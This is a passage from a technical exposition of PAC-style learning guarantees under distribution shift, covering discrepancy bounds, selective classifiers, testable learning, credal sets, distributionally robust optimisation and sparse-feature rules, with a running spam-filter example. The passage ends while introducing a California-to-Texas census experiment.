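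The bound is loose even when nothing shifts. If the best filter errs on 10% of messages and P = Q, then λ is 0.2 and the bound for ERM is about 30%, three times its actual error. Stavropoulos removes the training risk from the sum by changing what the learner looks for. It should find a randomised rule h that disagrees with each candidate on the test inputs no more often than the training labels do:

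D_Q(h, g) ≤ R_P(g) + ε for every g in H.

The condition involves no test labels. Setting g = h* in the first line of the derivation gives R_Q(h) ≤ λ + ε, which lowers the error bound in the example from 30% to 20%. The learner can train h to meet the condition under P, and the discrepancy then limits how badly the condition can fail under Q.

This gives a better guarantee but not necessarily a better filter. Suppose that 70% of customers want a certain newsletter, the distribution does not shift, and H contains only the filters that pass everything or block everything. To meet the condition, h has to pass the newsletter about 70% of the time, so it errs with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. ERM always passes it and errs with probability 0.30. The guaranteed upper bound on error is 0.60 for h and 0.90 for ERM, so h has the better guarantee even though it makes more errors.

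A few test labels help more than any of these refinements. One labelled photograph with a yellow pixel would settle the cat-and-dog example, and 500 labelled test messages would be enough to estimate a finished filter's error to within 6.1 percentage points. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also used test labels for training. They minimised α times the test error plus 1 − α times the training error, which differs from the risk under Q by at most (1 − α)(disc + λ). When they classified reviews as positive or negative, well-chosen intermediate values of α did better than using either sample alone or weighting all examples equally.

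Labelled data from many other sources can help too, if the test distribution is drawn from the same pool as the sources. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proves a bound for this case that shrinks as the number of training distributions grows, however many examples each one supplies. At a 5% failure probability, one of its terms is still 0.44 with 100 distributions and 0.14 with 1,000.

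### Leaving some messages unanswered

A filter can send doubtful messages to a person instead of labelling them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study such *selective classifiers* in *Beyond Perturbations*. Each consists of a rule h and a set S of inputs on which h answers. A classifier that rejects everything makes no errors, so they also limit how many messages from P it may reject. They can't set such a limit for Q, because a filter that has never seen anything like the test messages may have to reject all of them.

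The Rejectron algorithm uses n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It assumes that some rule f in H makes no errors under either distribution.

1. Run ERM on the labelled examples to get h, and let S contain every input.
2. Look for a rule c in H that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test examples, counting only disagreements inside S.
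3. If such a rule exists, remove from S all inputs on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each search for c takes one run of ERM. The engineer labels the training examples as h does and the test examples in S the opposite way, and counts each training example n + 1 times so that getting one wrong adds more to the total error than getting every example in S wrong.

When the algorithm stops, h is wrong inside S on at most a share ε of the test examples. Since f agrees with h on every training example, f is one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong more often inside S, the search would have found f or a candidate that disagrees with h even more often there, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

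The limit on rejections is another union bound. Rejectron never removes a training example from S. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and h together with the rules c determines S. If 1/ε is a whole number, that leaves at most |H|^(1/ε) possible sets. A set that excludes more than a share η of P contains all n training examples with probability at most e^(−ηn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of messages from P that Rejectron rejects is at most

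(ln|H|/ε + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For the message filter with ε = 0.04, the limit on rejections is (25 × 13.86 + 3.00)/10,000, or 3.5%. With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled messages, the filter errs on at most 4% of the test messages and would reject at most 3.5% of messages from P. Lowering both limits to 1% takes about 139,000 labelled and 139,000 unlabelled messages, compared with 1,686 labelled messages when the distribution does not shift. For infinite classes, Goldwasser and colleagues prove limits of order sqrt(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. They also show that for some classes no learner can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled test examples. The slow 1/√n rate therefore applies even though a perfect rule exists.

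In the cat-and-dog example, Rejectron picks one of the two rules as h, finds the other as c and rejects every photograph with a yellow pixel, so it makes no errors but also gives no answers. When the test inputs are merely rare in training, Rejectron can reject far more than necessary. If every input is at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, the share rejected under Q is at most Λ times the share rejected under P. With 5% of kind B in training, this bound allows the original filter to reject up to 20 × 3.5% = 70% of the test messages, whereas plain ERM already guarantees an error of at most 3.4% while answering all of them.

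The algorithm needs to see the test messages before it chooses S. Otherwise, a spammer could find one unwanted message that the filter passes and send it ten thousand times, and each copy could look normal on its own. Rejectron chooses S last, so its guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows h and then picks all the test messages. Goldwasser and colleagues used images of handwritten letters to test a variant that needs no training labels. In one test they repeated letters that the classifier got wrong, and in another they trained only on lower case and mixed capitals into the test set. The variant kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly the repeated letters or the capitals.

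If the best rule errs on a share η of messages under both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections total less than a constant times √η. At η = 1%, √η is 10%. The rejected messages will also tend to come from people missing from the training data. If kind B is a language that few early customers used, the filter will tend to reject its speakers' mail. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method in such cases and recommend collecting more varied data, even at greater expense.

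*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to programs that learn a sequence of actions by imitation. The program stops when the situation no longer resembles what it learned from, instead of skipping an input.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Running ERM once per round is impossible for many classes, and every known way of computing the discrepancy takes exponential time even for *halfspaces*, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore set a weaker goal, in which the learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and returns a rule. If it accepts, the rule's risk under Q must be at most ε with high probability (*soundness*). If the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it must accept with high probability (*completeness*), and the definition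 places no other conditions on Q.

For the message filter, one search by Rejectron is enough. After running ERM, the engineer looks for a consistent filter that disagrees with the chosen one on more than 1% of 10,000 unlabelled test messages, and rejects the test set if one exists. Otherwise, the chosen filter mislabels at most 1% of those messages, because the search included the perfect filter. If nothing has shifted, with probability at least 95% every consistent filter has a risk of at most 0.17%, so any two disagree on at most 0.34% of messages. In that case, the chance that some consistent filter disagrees with the chosen one on more than 1% of the test sample is less than one in a trillion, so the engineer almost always accepts. This takes far less data than the 139,000 messages that Rejectron needs for 1%, because the engineer may reject the whole test set.

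The check takes about 20 billion filter evaluations and would be infeasible with 100 switches. Klivans and colleagues get fast methods by assuming that the training inputs have a known, convenient distribution, such as independent normal features. One method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features. It rejects if any moment up to some degree differs noticeably between the test sample and the known distribution, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, polynomials that are close on average in training are also close on average in the test. To extend this to the rules in H, the method also needs each rule to lie between two polynomials that are close on average.

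The running time grows quickly with the degree of the moments. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree up to four. For a halfspace over d features that may not fit the labels perfectly, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. If some halfspace does fit them perfectly, another method reduces the exponent to the order of log(1/ε). When the training sample contains both labels, this method locates the dividing plane so precisely that only a thin wedge of inputs remains uncertain, then counts the test inputs in the wedge. When nearly all labels are the same, it uses low-degree moments to check that few test inputs lie far from the centre, where the rare label could occur.

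Testing for shift can take much longer than learning. For *convex sets*, regions that contain the straight line between any two of their points, ordinary learning under the normal distribution takes roughly 2^√d steps, where d is the number of features. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their guarantee needs about 2^d steps, up to a constant in the exponent. With 100 features, and ignoring such constants, this means roughly 2^100 steps instead of 2^10.

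Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because it doesn't require the learner to accept unless the training and test input distributions are identical. So the learner may reject a test set over a harmless change, such as a yellow pixel that the chosen rule ignores. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a *tolerant* version, in which the learner must also accept small shifts.

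The guarantee weakens when no rule is perfect, since no learner of this kind can get its error below a constant times λ. Earlier methods could also have an error of up to three times the best possible even without a shift. Stavropoulos replaces the soundness condition with the one on disagreements described above, and shows that learning is then at least as hard as ordinary agnostic learning. For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs, this gives a lower bound of about d^(1/ε) on the running time of methods that use the data only through approximate averages, which include many forms of gradient descent. The gap between this bound and d^(1/ε²) remains open. Stavropoulos also shows that, leaving computation aside, the number of examples needed depends on the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the rules in H can match random labels on a sample. If m examples are enough to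 make it smaller than ε, then m times a power of 1/ε is enough for learning. For classes that contain a constant rule and the opposite of each rule, no learner can succeed with much fewer than √m examples.

A selective classifier, which can reject single messages, was already known to yield a test for the whole test set. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the converse also holds for learners that work with every training distribution, even though rejecting a whole test set looks much cruder. If such a learner rejects a test set of m messages, it can distinguish a sample from P from a sample from Q. If the messages from P are then replaced by messages from Q one at a time, some single replacement must change the probability of acceptance by at least a constant divided by m. The learner can therefore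 tell, slightly better than by guessing, which distribution a single message came from.

Repeating this on smaller and smaller groups of messages divides the inputs into three types of region. The filter uses the learner's rule in regions where the learner accepts, and declines to answer in regions that contain almost only test messages. In the remaining regions, test messages are so rare that the filter can give any answer. The result is a selective classifier whose running time is at most polynomially longer.

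Earlier work had shown that selective classification with halfspaces, for arbitrary training distributions, is at least as hard as learning rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or ...", a long-standing open problem. Because of the equivalence, testing whole sets is just as hard, so the fast methods depend on their assumption of a convenient training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that a learner can learn halfspaces selectively in polynomial time, whatever the training distribution, if it may ask for the labels of inputs that it picks itself before it sees any test data. For the company, that means paying people to label messages that the engineer has made up, as well as the ones that customers received.

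## A test distribution known only to lie in a set

Sometimes an engineer has to choose a filter before seeing any test messages. Suppose the company knows only that its future customers will receive a mix of the two kinds, with kind B making up between 5% and 100% of the messages.

The possible test distributions then form a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. An *extreme member* is one that is not a mixture of others. The extreme members here are the 5% mix and the distribution with only kind B. A rule's risk under a mixture is the weighted average of its risks under the parts, so its highest risk over the set occurs at an extreme member. For the filter that errs on 1% of kind A and 30% of kind B, the engineer has to check only two risks, 0.0245 and 0.30.

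### Two versions of realisability

In *Reasoning with random sets*, Cuzzolin (2024) proposed, as future work, a PAC analysis in which the training and test distributions may differ but come from the same random set. Cuzzolin tries this with a credal set in the paper on realisability from the same year, assuming that the training examples come from one member P and looking for a bound on ERM's risk under every member at once. A rule is now bad if its risk exceeds ε under at least one member. The theorem is a sketch, because its bound is an unspecified function of the class, the credal set and δ.

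The classical proof shows first that ERM returns a consistent rule and then that a bad rule is consistent with probability at most e^(−εn). Both steps need a new justification in this setting.

*Credal realisability* means that some rule in H has zero risk under some member of the set. It does not guarantee that ERM can find a rule with zero training error. Suppose the best filter in H labels every message of kind B correctly but mislabels 2% of kind A. Credal realisability holds because the filter is perfect for the member with only kind B. But on 10,000 training messages, 5% of them kind B, the filter makes about 190 errors, and H may contain no filter that fits the training data perfectly. Cuzzolin notes that one could assume that the training data come from the same member under which a rule has zero risk, which restores the guarantee.

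*Uniform credal realisability* means that every member of the set has a perfect rule, possibly a different one for each member. Some rule therefore makes no errors on the training data, whichever member produced them, so ERM returns a consistent rule.

If H is finite, this condition implies that a single rule is perfect for every member of the set. Suppose instead that every rule h in H had positive risk under some member P_h. Since the set is convex, it also contains the equal mixture of these members. Under this mixture, the risk of each rule h is at least 1/|H| times its risk under P_h, which is positive, so no rule would be perfect, contrary to the assumption. People therefore label messages in the same way under every member, and the members differ only in how often each message turns up.

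The second step still fails, because the target error ε refers to the worst member of the set, while the training sample comes from the training member. For example, the set could be extended so that kind B makes up anything from 0% to 100% of messages, and H could contain the perfect filter and a twin that reverses every verdict on kind B. If the training data contain only kind A, the twin is always consistent. If they come from the 5% mix, the twin gets 100 messages right with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006. For a target error of 50%, the factor e^(−εn) gives a bound below 10^-21.

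### A common weight ratio

The weight ratio from the case of rare test inputs closes this gap if it holds across the whole set. Let r be the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all members P and Q and all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε. A bad rule's risk exceeds ε under some member, so it exceeds rε under every possible training member. Putting rε where the classical proof has ε then gives

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (rn).

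Under uniform credal realisability, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's rule then has risk at most ε under every member of the set. The examples must be independent but can come from different members, because a bad rule errs on each one with probability greater than rε.

The engineer has to compare only extreme members to find r. If Q(E) ≥ ε for a mixture Q, some extreme member gives E at least as much probability as Q does, and some extreme member gives it no more than P does. If the share of kind B can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, r is zero, because the training data might contain only kind B, in which case the engineer would learn nothing about kind A. If the engineer knows that the training data come from the 5% mix, P is that mix, so r is 0.05 and the bound is again 3.4%. If the share lies between 5% and 50%, r is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 whichever member the training data come from. The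 bound is then 1.7% with 10,000 messages, and guaranteeing 1% takes about 16,900 messages.

The ratio r is smaller when the set is less specific. If the engineer knows only that the mean square of the density ratio is at most 20, the formula of Aigner-Horev and colleagues gives an r of about 0.0005 at a target error of 1%, a hundredth of its value for the known shift.

### Counting only the rules that could be bad

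In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) build a credal set from several earlier data sets, each with its own distribution. They then run ERM on a new sample drawn from some member P of that set. Their main theorem for the realisable case bounds the risk under the same P, so it involves no shift between training and test.

The credal set only reduces the number of rules in the union bound. The classical proof replaces the unknown number of bad rules by |H|. Caprio and colleagues instead count the rules that are bad under at least one extreme member. If m is that number,

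ε = (ln m + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The number m itself depends on ε, so one has to search for a value that fits. In their experiment, H has 100 classifiers, δ is 0.05, and the credal set consists of all mixtures of three normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The centres are −5, 0 and 5 in one version and −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the other.

| | Centres far apart | Centres close together |
|---|---|---|
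| Credal bound, n = 10 | 0.74500 | 0.73777 |
| Classical bound, n = 10 | 0.76009 | 0.76009 |
| Credal bound, n = 500 | 0.01516 | 0.01514 |
| Classical bound, n = 500 | 0.01520 | 0.01520 |
| Total variation diameter | almost 1 | 0.08 |

The improvement is about 2 to 3% at n = 10 and less than half a percent at n = 500. Both bounds shrink like 1/n, although Caprio and colleagues call this a faster rate. As n grows, ε falls and almost every imperfect rule counts as bad. With the centres far apart, the number of bad rules was 86 at n = 10, 99 at n = 400 and 98 at n = 500. The number cannot fall as n grows if the class is fixed, so the rows probably use different classes. The bound depends on the logarithm of m, so halving it for the message filter would require that only about 229 of the 1,048,576 filters could be bad.

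If the test distribution is a different member Q, Caprio and colleagues add to the bound the *total variation diameter* of the set, the largest total variation distance between any two members. The table's last row gives it for the two experiments. At n = 500, the bound for a different member is 0.095 with the close centres and vacuous with the distant ones. For the message filter with shares between 5% and 50%, the diameter is 0.45, so the bound stays above 45% however many messages the company collects, while the weight ratio gave 1.7%.

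Another corollary lets the distribution change partway through the sample. ERM runs separately on the data before and after the change, and the corollary bounds the sum of the two risks, each under its own distribution. With 10,000 messages split in half, the bound on this sum is four times the bound for the whole sample. The proof combines two guarantees that can each fail with probability δ, so the stated failure probability should be 2δ instead of δ.

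### The version without a perfect rule

Caprio and colleagues also count bad rules in the case where every rule makes errors, but their proof for this case has a flaw. They call a rule bad if its *empirical* risk differs by more than ε/2 from its risk under some extreme member of the credal set. Which rules are bad then depends on the sample, but the union bound requires a list fixed before the sample is drawn. Suppose the credal set contains only P. On a typical sample, every rule's empirical risk is close to its true risk, so no rule is bad, and the argument would imply that a misleading sample has probability zero.

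One can repair the theorem by calling a rule bad if its excess risk exceeds ε under some extreme member. This list does not depend on the sample. ERM can pick a bad rule only if that rule makes no more training errors than the best rule under P. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the two rules' losses, limits the probability of this to e^(−nε²/2). If m rules are bad, the union bound gives

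ε = sqrt(2(ln m + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The experiment that Caprio and colleagues offer in support of their theorem has a separate problem. The reported values of the new bound, which run from 0.76009 at n = 10 to 0.01520 at n = 500, match those of the classical *realisable* bound in the earlier experiment. The theorem's formula cannot produce these numbers. It has a square root and contains ln(2/δ), so even a single bad rule would give 0.859 at n = 10 and 0.121 at n = 500. The values reported for the classical bound without a perfect rule are also too low. The value of 0.849 at n = 10 matches the formula with base-10 logarithms, but natural logarithms give 1.288.

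The measured excess risk stayed below the reported values, for example 0.04 against 0.076 at n = 100, but those values are not the theorem's bound. Giving up realisability makes the bound at least eight times as large at n = 500, although Caprio and colleagues conclude that the bound becomes only slightly looser.

They acknowledge that their results cover only the zero-one loss and that they assume the new sample's distribution belongs to the credal set. They leave guaranteeing that this assumption holds, and testing on real data, to future work.

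The assumption can fail even for the data that define the set. In one of their worked examples, the first data set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower limit on each value's probability is its smallest share in any data set where it occurs, so the number 4 gets a probability of at least 1/3. The second data set contains no 4s, so its distribution lies outside the credal set.

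### Changing messages and disagreeing labellers

The diameter combines two problems in one number. Customers may receive different messages than before, or people may disagree about how to label them. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Caprio and colleagues, separates the two. It lists the plausible input distributions and labellers, pairs each distribution with each labeller, and takes all mixtures of the pairs as the credal set.

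Suppose the input distributions are the mixes with 5% and 50% of kind B, and two labellers agree about kind A but give opposite labels to a fifth of kind B. The distance between the two mixes is 0.45. The labellers disagree about 1% of messages under the first mix and 10% under the second. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if two pairs of input distribution and labeller differ in both components, the distance between them is at most the distance between the input distributions plus the smaller of the two disagreement rates. The diameter is therefore 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46.

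They call the interaction a gating effect. A company that trains on the 5% mix hardly notices that its labellers disagree, but a shift towards kind B makes the disagreement ten times as common. If the inputs do not change, the diameter equals the largest disagreement rate between any two labellers. With two labellers, the company can estimate that rate by having both label the same messages. With 1,000 messages, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability.

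This helps the company decide whether to collect more varied messages or settle how people should label them, but it does not reduce the bound on the filter's error.

### Minimising the worst-case risk

So far the learner has been ERM, which ignores the set. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) uses the set to choose the rule. It picks the rule with the smallest worst-case risk:

choose h in H to minimise the maximum of R_Q(h) over all Q in the set.

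The original filter has error rates of 1% on kind A and 30% on kind B, and a cautious filter has 8% and 10%. On the training mix, which is 5% kind B, their risks are 0.0245 and 0.081, so ERM selects the original filter given enough data. If the share of kind B may be anywhere between 5% and 100%, their worst-case risks are 0.30 and 0.10, so DRO selects the cautious one. With the cautious filter, the company loses 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on the training mix but gains 20 if all messages are of kind B.

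DRO still has to estimate these risks. If the engineer can tell the two kinds apart, the 500 training messages of kind B are enough to estimate every filter's error on that kind to within 13.5 percentage points. The usual three-step comparison then guarantees a worst-case risk within about 27 points of the lowest possible. This calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality and doesn't assume that a perfect filter exists.

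DRO differs from ERM here only because the set distinguishes kind A from kind B. Aigner-Horev and colleagues study sets that contain every distribution within some divergence of P, with the zero-one loss. For these sets, a rule's worst-case risk depends only on its ordinary risk and never falls as that risk rises, so ERM also minimises the worst-case risk on the sample. If the average square of the density ratio may be as large as 20, the worst-case risk is about 70% for the original filter and 100% for the cautious one, because the shift can concentrate on the cases each filter gets wrong.

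Aigner-Horev and colleagues also prove that ERM needs at most logarithmically more examples than the best possible learner for this goal. When no rule is perfect and the set limits the average k-th power of the ratio, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε² for k of at least 2, as it does without a shift. For k between 1 and 2 it grows faster, for example like 1/ε³ at k = 1.5.

### Bounds without the size of the class

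Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that DRO can have a bound in which |H| does not appear. Let h_D be DRO's choice, let h* be the best rule under the test distribution Q, and suppose that Q belongs to the set. Then

R_Q(h_D) ≤ worst-case risk of h_D ≤ worst-case risk of h*.

The second step holds because h_D has the lowest worst-case risk in H. The excess risk of h_D is therefore at most the worst-case risk of h* minus the risk of h* under Q. For the two filters with Q equal to the 5% mix, this bound is 0.30 − 0.0245, or about 0.28, and the actual excess risk is 0.057.

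The argument avoids dependence on the size of the class by assuming that the set contains Q and that the learner can compute worst-case risks exactly. In practice the learner builds the set around the training sample and has to make it large enough to contain Q. Zeng and Lam analyse this construction for several distances between distributions. With the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, the sampling error term shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for examples with d > 2 numerical features. With ten features, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. The distance between P and Q also remains in the bound, and the learner has to know it to choose the size of the set.

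Their experiments favour DRO by a wide margin. In one setting with 200 examples, DRO's excess risk was below 10^-20 and ERM's was around 10. But the learner knew the value of the best decision in advance, and that decision had zero loss whatever the data, which gives DRO an obvious advantage.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare ERM and DRO under one specific shifted test distribution instead of the worst one. They assume that changing an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, which rules out the zero-one loss for most rules on numerical inputs. If W is the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, their bound on ERM's excess risk under Q is

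L × W + (lowest risk under P − lowest risk under Q) + a sampling error of order 1/√n.

For DRO over all distributions within a radius ρ of the sample, L × W becomes

L × max(W − ρ, 0) + penalty,

where the penalty is the largest amount by which the risk of the best rule under P can rise within that radius. The other terms are the same up to constants.

A larger radius covers larger shifts but raises the penalty, which can be as large as L × ρ. When it is that large, DRO's bound is no better than ERM's, and it is worse if the radius exceeds the actual shift. This happens in the paper's example, where a decision x between 0 and 1 has loss |1 − xz| and z is always 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. If z is 1.2 at test time, both have a loss of 0.2. ERM's bound is exactly 0.2, but DRO's bound with a radius of 0.5 is 0.5. DRO has the better guarantee only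 when the best rule under P is less sensitive to changes in the data than L allows.

Li and colleagues also analyse *robust satisficing*, which does not set a radius. The learner accepts a chosen loss on the training sample and keeps any further loss as small as possible relative to the size of the shift. If it accepts a loss of 0.2 in the example, it chooses x = 0.8. Its loss is 0.04 when z rises to 1.2 and 0.36 when z falls to 0.8. ERM loses 0.2 in the second case.

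According to Li and colleagues' bounds, DRO has the advantage when the engineer knows how large the shift is but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the engineer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. When the engineer knows nothing about the shift beyond the training sample, Li and colleagues see no principled way to set either method's parameter.

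## A shift confined to features the rule does not use

Weight ratios and credal sets compare the training and test distributions of whole messages, but a filter uses only some properties of a message. If it uses only the links, the attachments and the sender's address, a change of language cannot affect its classifications unless those three properties change too. A guarantee can then hold even for kinds of messages that never occurred in training. But a filter that uses the language may fit the training messages just as well, so we also need a reason to expect that the learner will not choose it.

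### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some future date, say 1 January 2030, and all of them were green. Goodman calls an object *grue* if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald examined from 2030 onwards.

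Goodman argued that mentioning a date in its definition does not make "grue" more complicated than "green", because which word needs a date depends on the language. He defined *bleen* as the reverse of grue, with blue before 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before 2030 and bleen", so for them "green" is the complicated word. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that a new symbol Ξ can stand for all of a theory's assumptions, so that the whole theory reads Ξ = 0, just as some code gives any filter a one-bit name.

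Without a distribution shift, the choice of vocabulary matters little. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect", because translating from one vocabulary to the other usually adds only a fixed number of bits to a rule's description. By the description-length bound, ten extra bits require 693 more examples at a target error of 1%. But we cannot distinguish green from grue by examining emeralds before 2030, however many we examine. Aaronson also calls the assumption that training and test distributions are the same the most serious drawback of the PAC model, and he and colleagues later tried to relax it.

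### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner receives the world already divided into features, much as we receive sight and hearing separately, and they prefer *sparse* rules, which depend on few features. In their model of the grue puzzle, each gem has two features: the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A rule predicts whether the gem is green (1) or blue (0). The "green" rule always answers e, while the "grue" rule answers e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards. The green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so a learner restricted to one-feature rules cannot pick grue.

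For the general theorem, suppose each input has N features and the true rule f uses at most k of them. Let H be the class of rules that use at most k features. For any rule h in H, let A be the set of features that h or f uses, which contains at most 2k features. Whether h is wrong about an input depends only on the values of the features in A. If P and Q give those features the same joint distribution, they give the event "h is wrong" the same probability:

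R_Q(h) = R_P(h).

The remaining features can change in any way, even so much that the total variation distance between P and Q is 1. The classical proof bounds the right-hand side. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

for every Q that agrees with P on the features in A. The only random thing here is the training sample, so one failure probability covers all the rules and all the test distributions at once. The learner doesn't need to know Q or which features f uses. But A depends on h, so two consistent rules may have guarantees for different sets of test distributions.

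There are at most N^k ways to choose k features, so the search over features adds at most k ln N to ln|H|. Suppose the engineer describes each message by 1,000 yes-or-no features and some perfect filter uses three of them. Three features have eight combinations of values, and a truth table lists the verdict for each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 truth tables. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose the three features. That makes about 43 billion filters with a natural logarithm of 24.47, and the engineer needs

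n = (24.47 + 3.00) / 0.01 ≈ 2,750

messages for 1% error. Someone who already knew the right three features would need 854. With a million features to search instead of 1,000, the requirement rises only to about 4,800. Using more features at once costs far more, because ten features have 2^1024 truth tables, and the engineer would then need about 76,700 messages.

The bound for three features is 0.27% with the company's 10,000 messages. It applies to kind B messages even if none occurred in training, as long as the features in A have the same joint distribution in kind B messages as in the training messages.

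Keeping each feature as common in the test as in training is not enough. Suppose two features each hold for half of all messages in both, but always occur together in training and never occur together in the test. If people want to block the messages that have exactly one of the two features, a filter that passes everything makes no training errors and is wrong about every test message.

### Why the true rule's features are not enough

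It is not enough for P and Q to agree on the features that the true rule uses, because the learned rule may use others. In the cat-and-dog example, the true rule uses only the animal, whose distribution may be the same in training and test, but the learned rule, x XOR y, also uses the pixel. The set A therefore contains the pixel, which changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this rule.

How much sparsity helps here depends on k. With k = 1 the class excludes the XOR rule, but with k = 2 it contains both rules, both are consistent, and the theorem gives no reason to pick the simpler one. The engineer has to add that preference by trying k = 1, then 2, then 3, and stopping at the first consistent filter. As with the extra switches, the engineer has to divide the failure probability among the values of k beforehand. If k = 3 gets an eighth of it, a filter with three features needs 208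 more messages.

A preference for rules that use few features can still fail in two ways. If every unwanted training message has both an unknown link and a certain font, "block unknown links" and "block that font" each use one feature, so the preference doesn't favour either. The true rule may also use more features than the simplest rule that fits the training data. If speakers of a new language want the opposite verdict on every message, the simplest consistent filter will misclassify all their mail. Preferring few features assumes that unseen inputs do not behave this way, and the impossibility theorems for unseen inputs show that some such assumption is necessary.

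### Partial agreement and imperfect rules

Exact agreement on A is a lot to ask, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that uses the weight ratio, computed only over events that depend on the features in A. If this ratio is at least r, the formula for rare test inputs applies again:

n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (rε).

Suppose no combination of values of the features in A is more than five times as common in the test data as in the training data. Then r is at least 0.2, and reaching 1% error takes about 13,700 messages instead of 2,750. The weight ratio of whole messages could still be zero, in which case the earlier bound would give no guarantee.

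When no rule is perfect, let f* be the rule in H with the smallest sum of training and test risk. That sum is the joint risk λ from the discussion of unseen inputs. Let τ be the lowest risk under P of any rule in H. The derivation from the triangle inequality then carries over, with one change in the step from P to Q. Given enough data, ERM's rule h has a risk under P of at most τ + rε, so h and f* disagree on at most a share τ + rε + R_P(f*) of the training distribution. That disagreement depends only on the features that one of them uses, so under Q it is at most 1/r times as large, or else below ε. The result is

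R_Q(h) ≤ (τ + λ) / r + ε.

With r = 1, this is like the earlier bound without the discrepancy term. This helps in the cat-and-dog example, where the discrepancy was 1. But the bound is still loose for the same reason as before, and a small r makes it looser. If the best filter errs on 1% of messages under both distributions, the bound is 3% plus ε at r = 1 and 15% plus ε at r = 0.2. If it errs on 10%, the bound at r = 0.2 is above 1, so it is vacuous.

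More data reduces only ε, and slowly. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n = 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (rε)².

For the three-feature filters and ε = 1%, that is about 563,000 messages at r = 1 and 14 million at r = 0.2.

### When the axes are arbitrary

Sparsity depends on how the data are represented. If two numerical features u and v are recorded as u + v and u − v, a rule that used only u needs both new features, even though the data contain the same information and the rule makes the same predictions. The first layer of a neural network often mixes all its inputs in a similar way.

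Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*, which are rules that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of its features. Such a rule has the form

f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a table of weights that turns the N features into k sums, and g is any function from an allowed class. The proof is the same as before, except that P and Q must now agree on the joint distribution of all the sums that h or f uses. Rotating the axes changes the weights but not the number of sums, so a rule that uses one sum in the old coordinates still uses one in the new ones.

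This freedom requires many more examples. The three-feature filters have a VC dimension of at most 35, because there are fewer than 2^36 of them. Rules that compare one weighted sum of 1,000 features with zero have a VC dimension of 1,000. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to N instead of its logarithm, and Aaronson and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general.

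The function g also needs limits. Let g be a fixed function that returns 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 otherwise. Suppose the points lie on the first axis at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on from the origin, and let W be a direction whose first coordinate is a number between 0 and 1. The binary digits of this number can encode any list of labels, because multiplying it by 2, 4 or 8 moves its first, second or third digit to just before the binary point, and g returns that digit. The class of rules g(Wx) therefore has infinite VC dimension, even though g is fixed. Aaronson and colleagues prove a finite bound for rules that combine a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which include neural networks with the usual piecewise linear units.

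### From California to Texas

To see whether sparse rules cope better with a real shift, Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 2024 census survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas. They coded each category as its own yes-or-no column, which produced 711 columns, 287 of them from the ten features usually chosen for this task.

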